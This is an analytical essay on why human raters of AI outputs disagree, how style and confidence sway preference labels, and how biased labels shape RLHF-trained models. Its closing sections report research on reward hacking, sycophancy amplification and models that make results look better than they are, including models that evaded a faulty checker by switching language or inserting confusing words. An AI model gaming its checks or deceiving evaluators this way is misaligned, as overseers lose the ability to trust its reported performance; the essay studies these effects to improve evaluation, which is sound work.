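| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

The odds of disagreement are the share of cases with disagreement divided by the share without it. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied these odds by 2.55, compared with prompts that had no uncertainty. Real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. The 95% confidence interval for its effect corresponds to a disagreement rate between about 11% and 16%, which is compatible with a small effect but not a doubling.

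Physicians didn't disagree more when medicine had no settled answer, probably because they were judging whether a response met a criterion, not choosing a treatment. Two physicians who would treat a patient differently can agree that a response explained the uncertainty properly.

Nobody varied the missing information in an experiment, so something else about these prompts may have contributed to the disagreement. Prompts that lack context may, for example, come with criteria that are harder to apply. Across HealthBench, physicians split on 30% of judgments on criteria about seeking context, but on only 19% for criteria about hedging. A direct test would have physicians judge the same response with and without the missing details. The three types of prompt also explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it must have other causes or depend on gaps that matter only for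 particular responses.

The psychiatrists also lacked information. One told Jafari and colleagues that raters have to imagine who is receiving a response and may imagine different people. Missing information is a weaker explanation for the disagreement in GDPval, where raters considered only about 8% of the tasks underspecified. Agreement was 71%, and even total disagreement on those tasks would account for only about 8 of the remaining 29 percentage points.

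### Vague criteria

GDPval's raters had to weigh correctness, and often structure, style, formatting and appearance, in a single ranking. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on following instructions and calculating correctly. A rater who cares most about a clean slide deck and one who cares most about the numbers could therefore rank the two models' work in opposite orders without either making an error. Such differences in priorities could plausibly explain much of the disagreement among raters, but this hasn't been tested. GDPval used raters' written reasons to analyze why models lost, but not to analyze why raters disagreed.

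A list of criteria leaves physicians less freedom in grading, but they still have to decide whether a response meets each one. In *ClinConsensus*, agreement was very low in about 28% of cases for the two models with the lowest scores, compared with about 6% for the three with the highest. Zheng and colleagues found that the low-agreement cases often involved plausible answers that left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or who shouldn't take a drug. Physicians may disagree about whether to give credit for implied advice. But the groups of physicians grading each model ranged from 4 to 31 people, so some of the differences between models may come from who graded them.

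In HealthBench, the criterion explained 15.8% of the variation in verdicts but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. This suggests that a few badly worded criteria don't cause most of the disagreement. Physicians disagreed more about criteria with more evaluative wording, but differences in wording and length explained only 1.2% of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas also tried a model that let each physician treat each criterion differently. This split the 15.8% roughly in half, which suggests that physicians apply some criteria in their own consistent ways. The 81.8% of variation specific to the case did not change. Most disagreement seems to depend on how a criterion applies to a particular response, which is hard to anticipate when writing the criterion.

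Even clear criteria may not describe the answer a physician would give. Zheng and colleagues had physicians write their own answers to 285 cases, and an independent group of physicians found that the answers met only about 10 of the 30 criteria on average. Perhaps the writers were brief or didn't think the other 20 were necessary.

### Errors and borderline answers

When GPT-5 lost to a professional in GDPval, the researchers asked other experts how bad its work was. In 23% of these ratings, the expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's. Experts called it bad or catastrophic in about 29%, and acceptable but weaker in most of the rest. They could apparently tell that an earlier rater had preferred the human's work, since one of their options was to disagree with that rater. Some may have been reluctant to disagree, in which case 23% understates how often they did. These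 reversals show that many verdicts depend on who is grading, but we can't tell from them which rater was wrong or whether the two wanted different things.

*ClinConsensus* offers indirect evidence of random error in physicians' verdicts. Zheng and colleagues trained a small language model on these verdicts and tested it on answers from models it had not seen. It scored a macro-F1 of 0.844 against one group of physicians and 0.808 against the other, while the groups averaged 0.772 against each other. A consistent judge can match two inconsistent people better than they match each other, much as Goldberg's formulas outperformed the clinicians whose judgments they modeled. But the model may also have learned the physicians' shared mistakes, so its higher agreement doesn't prove it is more accurate.

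Random error should be most common on borderline items, as it was for biopsies. Borgohain and Mariathas report this pattern in HealthBench, where physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses and split on those in between. But they used the same verdicts to measure disagreement and quality, which they defined as how often physicians passed a response, so any response that split physicians would score in the middle by definition.

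Suppose two physicians toss coins to decide whether each response meets a single criterion. About half the responses get one pass and one fail, so their measured quality is 50% and the physicians disagree on every one of them. The other responses score 0% or 100%, with no disagreement. Disagreement therefore peaks at middling quality, although the verdicts have nothing to do with the responses. HealthBench's measure pools more verdicts, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

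Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge this circularity and offer a partial check. When they left out the case in question and estimated quality from the remaining verdicts, quality explained 3.0% of the variation in disagreement, down from 8.3%. The remaining relationship is too strong to be chance, but they say it may still be partly circular. The pattern is also clearer for good responses than for bad ones. Physicians disagreed on 1.9% of cases with near-unanimous passes, but on 38.5% of cases in the lowest quality group, where fewer than half the verdicts were passes. A convincing test would need other physicians to score quality separately.

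Neither the HealthBench data nor the psychiatrists' ratings include repeat judgments, which would show more directly how much of the disagreement is random.

### Conflicting professional values

The psychiatrists provide the best evidence of conflicting values. On the scale for how clearly a response stated the AI's limits, Expert A's scores averaged 3.8 and Expert C's averaged 2.1. C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. In an interview afterwards, C said they gave high scores only to responses that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

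These accounts fit the scores, so A and C probably applied different rules. Jafari and colleagues could test this further by checking whether the few responses that C scored highly contained such a reminder. If a stricter rubric required one, the two psychiatrists would probably agree on which responses complied. A might still think the requirement unnecessary, in which case they would disagree about the rubric instead of the scores.

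The statistics don't show that A and C ranked the responses in opposite orders. Jafari and colleagues interpret the scale's Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203 to mean that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. But alpha can also be negative when one rater consistently scores higher than another, and the ICC for the same scale was slightly positive. C also gave nearly every response the same score, so C's scores barely ranked the responses at all.

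Jafari and colleagues also report that responses about suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement, and suggest that psychiatrists differ in how much risk they tolerate and how directive they want an AI to be. Their figures support a slightly weaker claim, because ratings differed by an average of 0.602 points for responses that might reinforce hallucinations, compared with 0.598 for suicide and 0.566 for self-harm. The lowest average was 0.461, for responses about ADHD, which is 0.137 points below suicide (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256). Unless the researchers chose that comparison in advance, the interval overstates the evidence for a difference, because the most and least contentious of ten categories will always differ somewhat by chance.

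The interviews make the ratings easier to understand, but they are limited evidence of what caused them. The researchers held the interviews after the rating was finished and used them to explain patterns they had already found. People can construct a coherent philosophy for scores they gave partly out of habit. Only one person represented each outlook, so nobody can separate the effect of C's concern for cultural context from the effect of C's personal strictness.

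The paper also describes its harm scales inconsistently. It says that 5 is the best score on every scale, but later says that high harm scores mean more harm. C gave the highest scores on both harm scales, averaging above 4.7. Jafari and colleagues take these scores to mean that C thought the responses were dangerous as well as inadequate. But if 5 is the best score, C thought they were almost harmless, and C's outlook was not uniformly stricter.

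Jafari and colleagues chose the three psychiatrists partly for their different specialties and outlooks, so a typical panel might agree more. All three had trained in the United States. The researchers call their result an existence proof and say other panels should repeat the work. That is fair, because the study makes a good case that professional values can cause disagreement but can't show how often they do.

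### Whether to average disagreement away

Developers commonly average raters' scores or take a majority vote, assuming that disagreement is noise. Averaging makes scores more reproducible. Across all eight scales, the ICC was 0.269 for a single psychiatrist and 0.525 for the average of three. A chatbot also has to give some answer to a suicidal user, so the developer can't leave every disagreement unresolved.

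Jafari and colleagues object that an average may represent nobody's view. If psychiatrist A gives a response 4 because it refers the user to a professional, and psychiatrist C gives it 2 because it lacks an explicit reminder, the average of 3 reflects neither rule. The researchers call averaging a policy choice because it determines which mistakes the system will make and who will suffer from them. The average also depends on who was hired, since a panel with two psychiatrists like C would produce lower averages than one with two like A, however precisely the developer measured them.

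Borgohain and Mariathas point out that if a benchmark records every physician's verdict, researchers can distinguish a model that is wrong from one that agrees with a minority of physicians. But the recorded verdicts can also include errors. If three out of ten physicians overlook a dangerous drug interaction, a model shouldn't learn to treat their verdict as a legitimate minority view.

Most datasets also contain too few verdicts per case to show how opinion is divided. About 94% of HealthBench cases had only two raters, so nearly every disagreement was a tie. Two randomly chosen physicians will disagree half the time if the profession is evenly divided, and still about 10% of the time if it is divided 95 to 5. A developer can't tell from a single tie which situation applies.

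Resolving the dispute depends on whether there is a fact that the raters are trying to report. When there is one, as with a drug interaction, averaging makes sense if errors are random, and a minority view is valuable mainly because it might be right. When the question is what a chatbot ought to do, the disagreement may be the finding. Developers then need somebody with the authority to choose, in Coyne's sense, and averaging the labels only hides that choice.

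Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion between raters would help, because one psychiatrist would have to abandon a professional philosophy. They also think longer training might simply produce conformity. This is convincing for the dispute between A and C over reminders, but less so where raters imagined different users, since a few more details might have led them to agree. Because the disagreements have different causes, developers have a good practical reason to store each rater's verdict and reasons rather than only an average, from which the individual verdicts can't be recovered.

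### When the system is more accurate than its judges

Even experts who agree can be less accurate than the system they are judging. A Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026 tested MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which one language model plays five physicians, including one who looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The system solved about 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians who could consult reference materials solved about 36%, according to 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report.

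*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. A physician or AI system started with a few sentences about the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests before committing to a diagnosis. A separate language model with the full case file revealed only what they asked for. If they ordered a test that wasn't in the file, this model invented a result consistent with the case. The reference standard was the published final diagnosis.

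In one of the 2026 cases, a patient had leg weakness, kept falling, bruised easily, and had bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 alone investigated nerve problems and ended with an explanation that combined several factors. MAI-DxO found that the patient had had gastric bypass surgery and rarely ate fruit. It proposed scurvy, which a vitamin C test confirmed.

The physicians' opinions could not have served as the reference standard for these cases. A perfect system would score only 36% against the diagnoses of a physician who is right 36% of the time, and a majority vote wouldn't help in cases that most physicians get wrong.

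Physicians might do much better if they could compare two diagnoses and see the evidence for each, because recognizing a correct diagnosis can be easier than finding it. The vitamin C result would probably persuade most of them that the patient had scurvy. But to learn how far to trust such preferences, researchers would have to check them against confirmed diagnoses. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a physician had rejected the system's answer because it was wrong or because she had missed the disease.

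A confirmed diagnosis also makes the rater's job much easier, because she only has to judge whether two descriptions refer to the same disease, not work out what is wrong with the patient. A physician who would never have thought of scurvy can still see that "vitamin C deficiency" is the right answer once she has the case file. In the 2025 version, a language model made this comparison using a five-point scale written by physicians. Physicians checked 112 of its verdicts and disagreed with only five. Kappa was 0.70 for the AI system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the human ones.

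Published diagnoses can be wrong. Some may depend on specialists' interpretation of tissue or images, and the journal may favor cases in which doctors eventually found an answer. The test therefore provides little evidence about patients whose illness nobody ever identifies. But the published diagnoses did not depend on the opinions of the physicians being tested, so the test could show that the system was more accurate than they were.

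The comparison is less informative about how the system would perform against a hospital. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, criticized the earlier version for testing only 21 generalists and denying them textbooks and colleagues. The 2026 study partly addresses these criticisms. In a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, 박 (2026) writes that generalists solved 22% of the cases without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On a separate set of emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. 박 also relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that hospitals normally give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans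 a hospital study.

The psychiatrists had no confirmed answers to check their ratings against. "There's no blood test for a good response," one of them told Jafari and colleagues. If a model learned to help suicidal users better than these psychiatrists could, the psychiatrists might still give its responses low scores. Researchers would have to follow the users to discover the mistake, checking whether they sought help, stayed in treatment and recovered.

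## What raters respond to when they cannot check the content

A rater who can't tell which of two answers is more accurate can still see which is longer, tidier or more confident, and the interface usually makes her choose. The Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer a single score, so it doesn't separate the answer's quality from its appearance. Splitting the difference in scores into two parts does:

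P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × Δq + b × Δs)))

Here Δq is how much better A is than B, Δs is how much better A looks, and a and b are the weights the rater gives to quality and surface appeal. Suppose A is better by one unit but B looks better by one unit, so Δq is 1 and Δs is −1. If the rater can check the content, her weights might be a = 3 and b = 0.5, and she picks A 92% of the time. If she can't, they might be a = 0.3 and b = 1, and she picks A 33% of the time.

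The formula represents the claim that raters give less weight to quality as outputs get harder to check. The weight they give to style doesn't have to rise for them to prefer the worse output. If b had stayed at 0.5 while a fell to 0.3, the rater would still have picked A only 45% of the time. If both weights had instead fallen to a tenth of their original size, she would have picked A 56% of the time. Her labels would be noisy, but a large panel of raters like her would usually choose A, while a large panel with a = 0.3 and b = 1 would usually choose B.

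### How to test the claim

To estimate the two weights, researchers need pairs in which quality and appearance vary independently. The formula predicts these results for the two raters above:

| Pair | Content she can check (a = 3, b = 0.5) | Content she can't check (a = 0.3, b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Same style, A is better: picks A | 95% | 57% |
| Same quality, B looks better: picks B | 62% | 73% |
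| A is better, B looks better: picks A | 92% | 33% |

Researchers can estimate a from the same-style pairs and b from the same-quality pairs, then use the mixed pairs to check whether the formula combines them correctly. To isolate the effect of difficulty, they could have raters judge the same pairs with either two minutes or an hour for each, or with and without reference books.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw no explanation or sources agreed with 78.2% of a language model's wrong answers and only 67.2% of its right ones. The researchers attribute this pattern to their choice of questions, since they deliberately picked ones that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot.

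### Planted errors and confident prose

Two experiments from 2023 showed how easily errors can escape raters. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 different ways. Some answers were correct, some contained planted factual errors, and some had correct content but bad spelling or grammar. Each type came in a version of about 100 words and another of about 50. The researchers recruited 377 crowd workers to compare the answers, along with 20 people they called experts, who had master's degrees from English-speaking countries. The resulting Elo ratings imply these win rates, counting a tie as half a win:

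| Comparison | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer beats one with major errors (both long) | 59% | 83% |
| Short correct answer beats long one with major errors | 42% | 69% |
| Correct answer with bad grammar beats one with major errors (both long) | 49% | 78% |

The major errors were obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The questions required no specialist knowledge, so the crowd workers could presumably have caught the worst errors if they had looked, but raters who don't check can produce the same labels as raters who are unable to. The experts clearly gave accuracy more weight than the crowd workers did, although the experts' figures are rough because they come from only 200 comparisons.

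Perhaps the crowd workers noticed the errors but cared more about detail. Wu and Aji explored this by asking for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. That made GPT-4 significantly better at judging accuracy but did not significantly improve the crowd workers' verdicts.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to write cautiously or authoritatively, or in simple or complex language. One group of crowd workers marked errors, and another scored overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowd workers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found, and the gap was larger for authoritative answers.

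The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowd workers reported more. These workers only had to say whether an answer contained an error, so the tone affected what they believed about accuracy rather than how they weighed accuracy against tone. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased, but those checks would have to be badly wrong to explain the opposite results.

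In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had participants read a language model's answers to questions and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The questions had known answers, but most were outside the participants' expertise. Participants were more confident after a long explanation, typically 64 to 115 words, than after a short one of 24 to 34 words. They were least confident when the model gave no explanation and only said how sure it was. But the extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. With long explanations, a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one 54% of the time, compared with 57% without any explanation and 50% for guessing.

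### What public votes reward

Much of the more recent evidence comes from public leaderboards. Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, shows users answers from two anonymous models and ranks the models by the users' votes. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe how the site corrects for style by adding length, headers, bold text and lists to its Bradley-Terry ranking model, each with its own weight. Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

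This regression resembles the two-weight formula, but it uses a single strength for each model instead of a quality measure for each answer. If a model's longer answers are also its better ones, the regression attributes some of that quality to length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that a step-by-step explanation may make an answer both longer and better.

Users of other sites also favored longer answers. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers won 67% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than their rivals, and 20% when they were 2,000 tokens shorter. Correcting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suggests they may have taken the delay as a sign of deeper thought. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the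 French government's voting site, suggests instead that people may see fast responses as more reliable. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which compares judgments in several languages, people favored longer answers most often in Hindi, judging the longer one more relevant 85.6% of the time.

Raters also respond to tone. In Arena's *Sentiment Control*, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to insult them. Those users wanted a negative tone, so correcting for it would remove part of what made the answers good.

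Some datasets show much weaker length effects. In the one that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyzes, the chosen answers averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940. But the answers in most pairs were nearly equal in length, so the small average difference doesn't show that the raters would ignore length if one answer were much longer.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers indirect evidence on whether raters give quality less weight when answers are harder to check. In user votes on models that search the web, the weight on length was 0.334 overall but only 0.156 when users wanted to look up a fact. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, a length advantage of one unit on the study's normalized scale would give the longer answer a 58% win rate overall and 54% for factual lookups. Users may rely less on length when an answer is easier to check,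 but they may also just want short answers to factual questions.

In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected researchers' votes on answers to questions about scientific literature. They estimated a weight of 0.141 on answer length, compared with 0.25 for Chatbot Arena and 0.33 for Search Arena. This fits the idea that people who know a subject rely less on appearances. But the questions and models differed between the sites, and Zhao and colleagues had removed most formatting from the answers.

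Citations help show what raters respond to because raters can see them at once but have to open the sources to check them. Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each cited page supported its claim in about 800 conversations. Supporting and irrelevant citations had almost the same weight in users' votes (0.285 and 0.273). By contrast, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people judging answers to research questions preferred fewer but more diverse citations. They also penalized answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, a flaw that raters can spot without opening any source. They still favored longer answers.

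All these leaderboard results are correlations. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to change one feature at a time. A language model rewrote an answer to add padding, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The study compared these two versions so that both were model rewrites. People judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three judgments per pair.

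People chose the flattering answer about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. Across the five features, the correlation with people's choices averaged −0.12, while the correlation with a reward model's choices was 0.36. People and reward models agreed most about lists. In a sample of the preference data used to train the reward models, the answer with a list won 65.5% of the time when the other had none.

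This is good evidence that people don't automatically fall for padding and flattery. But the rewrites were often crude. One turned a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure into "hemodynamic homeostasis through systolic/diastolic regulation". Most of the questions were also short and general, so the experiment provides little evidence about how raters judge answers they can't assess.

### Answers made up on the spot

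The two-weight formula assumes that a rater has stable weights, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels record no settled preference. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer political questions they have no opinion about, because they want to be cooperative or avoid seeming ignorant. When interviewers repeat the question months later, the new answer may bear little relation to the old one. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes. In other cases, people construct a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. In the formula, a non-attitude would have both weights at zero, while a constructed preference would have weights that change between occasions.

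Ghafouri and colleagues found that people sometimes scored identical replies inconsistently in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical reply at least 15 points apart, and classified 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. These percentages apply only to cases selected for inconsistency. In a broader set of near-duplicate pairs, the two scores were less than 15 points apart about 80% of the time.

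The finding that filtering raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts comes from another dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. The filter worked as follows:

1. Language models sorted the requests into themes.
2. For each rater, the researchers calculated how much her scores varied within a theme, using only themes in which she had rated at least five requests.
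3. They divided this by the variation in random sets of her scores of the same size. A ratio near 1 means that her scores varied as much within a theme as they would in a random selection.
4. They split the raters at the median ratio into a more consistent and a less consistent half.
5. For each request, they repeatedly drew five raters and recorded whether most of them scored it above 50 out of 100. They compared the results for all raters with those for each half.

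The majority verdict changed for 17 requests when the researchers used only the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half, according to an appendix. Some of these requests were probably so close to the cutoff that any change of raters could have reversed the verdict. Comparing these results with results from randomly chosen halves would show how many changes were due to inconsistency.

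The ratio is also a doubtful measure of inconsistency because it doesn't compare repeated judgments of the same request. Suppose a theme contains three mild requests and three dangerous ones. A rater who scores the mild ones 10 and the dangerous ones 90 has highly variable scores and could fall in the less consistent half, although all her judgments may be sound. The 18.6% therefore shows that the verdict depends heavily on who is on the panel, but not that nearly a fifth of the labels are meaningless. *PluriHarms* (2026) also notes that its raters judged requests, not model replies, so the figure may not apply to comparisons of outputs.

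Scores for reworded requests provide better evidence. When the same person scored two versions of a request that differed only in wording, the scores were more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of cases. One rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 for harm and a reworded version 0. But the 16.7% figure is based on only three pairs of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons, particularly those with clear differences in quality, probably reflect stable preferences.

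### When style is a fair clue

A rater can have good reason to pick the better-written answer. Clear writing helps people understand an answer, use it and find its errors, so for most purposes it is part of quality. It can also be a clue to qualities the rater can't check, because people who write carefully are often careful with facts too. In their experiment, Hosking and colleagues found fewer factual errors in answers written in complex language, so a rater would have had some reason to trust those answers more.

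A confident tone can also be a useful clue if the model sounds confident only when it has reason to be. Steyvers and colleagues varied how sure the model sounded. When they analyzed only the cases in which its tone matched its internal estimate of how likely it was to be right, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose 80% of the right answers to a set of questions are well written, but only 40% of the wrong ones are. A rater sees one right and one wrong answer and can't check either. If she picks the better-written one, and guesses when they are equally well written, she will be right 70% of the time. Ignoring style would reduce her accuracy to 50%.

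If developers train the model until 98% of both its right and wrong answers are well written, raters who judge by the writing will be right only 50% of the time. A clue is useful only while right answers show it more often than wrong ones. Careless human authors may not make the effort to polish their writing, but a language model can polish a false answer as easily as a true one, and training it on preferences for polish rewards it for doing so. Raters who keep relying on polish will also keep agreeing with one another, even when they are wrong.

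Developers optimize for these preferences. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). That version fell in the rankings when Arena corrected for style, emojis and sentiment. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that unequal access to Arena's data lets some companies overfit their models to the leaderboard.

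Statistical corrections can only remove influences somebody has thought to measure. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the site found two new biases in votes from comparisons that interrupted ordinary chats. Users favored the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model the user had been talking to. In August 2025, Arena had stopped correcting for style by default on its search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there.

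### Four tests for a preference label

Planted errors test whether raters notice flaws in the content. A developer takes answers that specialists have verified, inserts a realistic error into half of them, and mixes them all into the raters' ordinary work. The unaltered answers are necessary because a rater who marked everything wrong would otherwise appear to catch every error. The errors should resemble those the model really makes, because a rater who spots an absurd claim may still miss a division by zero several pages into an answer.

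Matching the style of two answers makes it harder for raters to choose by appearance. Zhao and colleagues asked models for plain text and then had another language model make the formatting consistent. If preferences change when the styles match, the original labels depended partly on style. Developers still have to check that the rewriting didn't alter the content. Matching also removes differences in clarity that users may care about, so it works better as a test for style effects than as a replacement for ordinary comparisons.

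A developer can use questions with verified answers to measure how often raters are right about the model's own mistakes, which planted errors may not resemble. The raters, who don't know the verified answers, compare a right answer with a wrong one. The developer should break down the results by style. Suppose a rater is right 90% of the time when the right answer is more polished and 40% of the time when it isn't. If the two cases are equally common, her 65% average hides how much she relies on polish.

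Developers can find labels with no stable preference behind them by having raters judge some items twice, even when they don't know the right answer. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to identify only very inconsistent raters. Swapping the order of the answers on the repeat also shows whether a rater favors one side of the screen. A rater who always picks the longer answer will still pass these tests because her choices are consistent.

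Developers can use planted errors and verified answers to measure raters' accuracy only on items that somebody could verify. To estimate how raters judge items that nobody can verify, a developer could test them on verified proofs of increasing length and see how quickly the weight they give to quality falls. If that weight is already close to zero for six-page proofs, the developer has little reason to trust the same raters' preferences between twelve-page proofs.

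## What training does with flawed labels

Two sets of preference labels with the same number of errors can have very different effects on the model trained on them. If raters misclick or lose concentration, their errors mostly cancel out, so training is slower but still moves the model in the right direction. If most raters favor the more polished answer whatever it says, training moves the model toward more polished answers.

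### Random errors

Suppose a share p of raters prefer output A to output B, and each label flips at random with probability e. The label then favors A in two cases: the rater prefers A and the label doesn't flip, or the rater prefers B and it does. Adding the two probabilities, p(1 − e) and (1 − p)e, gives

share of labels favoring A = e + (1 − 2e)p

If 80% of raters prefer A and 20% of labels flip, 68% of the labels favor A. In the Bradley-Terry model, A's lead over B falls from 1.39 points to 0.75. A keeps its lead as long as fewer than half the labels flip. A developer can still be equally sure of that lead, but needs nearly four times as many labels, because A's margin over an even split has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 18.

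Reward models can tolerate a lot of this noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports 80.4% accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, with a quarter of the training labels replaced by random ones, 75.7% with half replaced and 72.2% with three-quarters. Accuracy fell close to chance, at 53.2%, only when every label was random.

Real errors are probably spread less evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons, are noisy, and notes that disagreement is higher on complex or ambiguous prompts. Even if the errors on hard prompts are random, a higher error rate there makes the reward model learn smaller differences between good and bad answers. The policy then has less to gain from improving on hard prompts than on easy ones.

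A developer who knows the error rate can reverse the formula by subtracting e from the observed share and dividing by 1 − 2e. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a version of this correction for training directly on preference labels, and suggests that most real datasets have error rates of 5% to 20%. At an error rate of 50%, the labels carry no information and the correction would divide by zero.

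### Shared errors

Correcting for random errors can make shared errors worse. In the earlier example, 70% of raters prefer the invalid proof because it reads better. A developer who assumes that 20% of labels flipped at random would adjust the 70% to 83%, which increases the invalid proof's lead from 0.85 points to 1.61. The correction assumes that the majority is right and that random errors have made it look smaller than it is.

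Raters' condition while they work can bias their labels in a consistent direction on certain kinds of prompts, and raters who work under similar conditions may share that bias. The reward model is therefore likely to learn it as if it were part of what people want. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that more labels from similar raters would only reinforce the bias in the reward model.

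Methods for cleaning up noisy labels can also fail. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tied labeling errors to features of a simulated robot's behavior. These errors made a leading noise-resistant method perform much worse in some settings, and a method that made no attempt to remove noise outperformed it in most. A likely reason is that errors with a common cause are consistent with one another, so they don't stand out as errors.

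### From a biased reward to a biased policy

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's outputs in whatever way raises the reward model's score. How much that harms quality depends on whether quality and surface appeal compete. Suppose a policy has a fixed amount of effort to divide between quality q and surface appeal s, so that

q² + s² = 1

and the reward model's score is

w_q × q + w_s × s

where w_q and w_s are the weights it has learned from the raters. The score is highest when the policy divides its effort in the same proportions as the weights:

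q = w_q / √(w_q² + w_s²)

Recall the rater who could check the content, with weights of 3 for quality and 0.5 for appearance, and the one who couldn't, with weights of 0.3 and 1. Training on their labels leads to very different policies:

| | Weights 3 and 0.5 | Weights 0.3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality after training | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Surface appeal after training | 0.16 | 0.96 |

If the policy starts with 0.71 of each, training on the second set of weights lowers its quality by more than half while raising its score from 0.92 to 1.04. A developer who watches only the score would think the model had improved.

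The best policy's quality depends here only on the ratio of the weights. Random errors that cut both weights to a tenth, from 3 and 0.5 to 0.3 and 0.05, leave that quality at 0.99. Labelers' shared reliance on appearance changes the ratio, so it can change the quality too.

A policy that starts below its effort limit can improve in both quality and appearance for a while. Suppose both start at 0.2, and training on the second set of weights raises each in proportion to its weight. Quality climbs to 0.41 before the policy reaches its effort limit. After that, the policy can raise its score only by giving up quality for appearance, and quality falls back to 0.29. The early improvement in quality is therefore not evidence that further training will help.

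In practice developers usually penalize the policy for moving too far from the original model. The policy that best balances reward against this penalty is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model was equally likely to write the valid and the invalid proof, and 70% of raters prefer the invalid one. With β at 1, the trained model writes the invalid proof 70% of the time. With β at 0.5 it does so 84% of the time, and with β at 0.1 more than 99.9% of the time. A moderate bias among raters can thus become near-certain behavior in the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the same chain for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, from biased comparisons to a biased reward to a more biased policy.

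Missing information can cause similar problems even if raters reason perfectly about what they see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that when raters observe only part of what a system does, RLHF favors the policy whose behavior looks best to them. Unless that policy is also the best one, it makes its results look better than they are, puts effort into making good work visible instead of doing more of it, or both.

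### Errors a policy can exploit

To see how different errors affect training, researchers need to plant known errors and measure true performance throughout, which is easiest when a computer program replaces the rater. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker they had altered to make particular mistakes.

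Random errors mostly delayed learning. A checker that rejected correct answers in a certain format also mostly delayed it, because the models learned to avoid that format. A checker that rejected every answer in English caused only a longer delay. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to insert repetitive words that confused the language detector.

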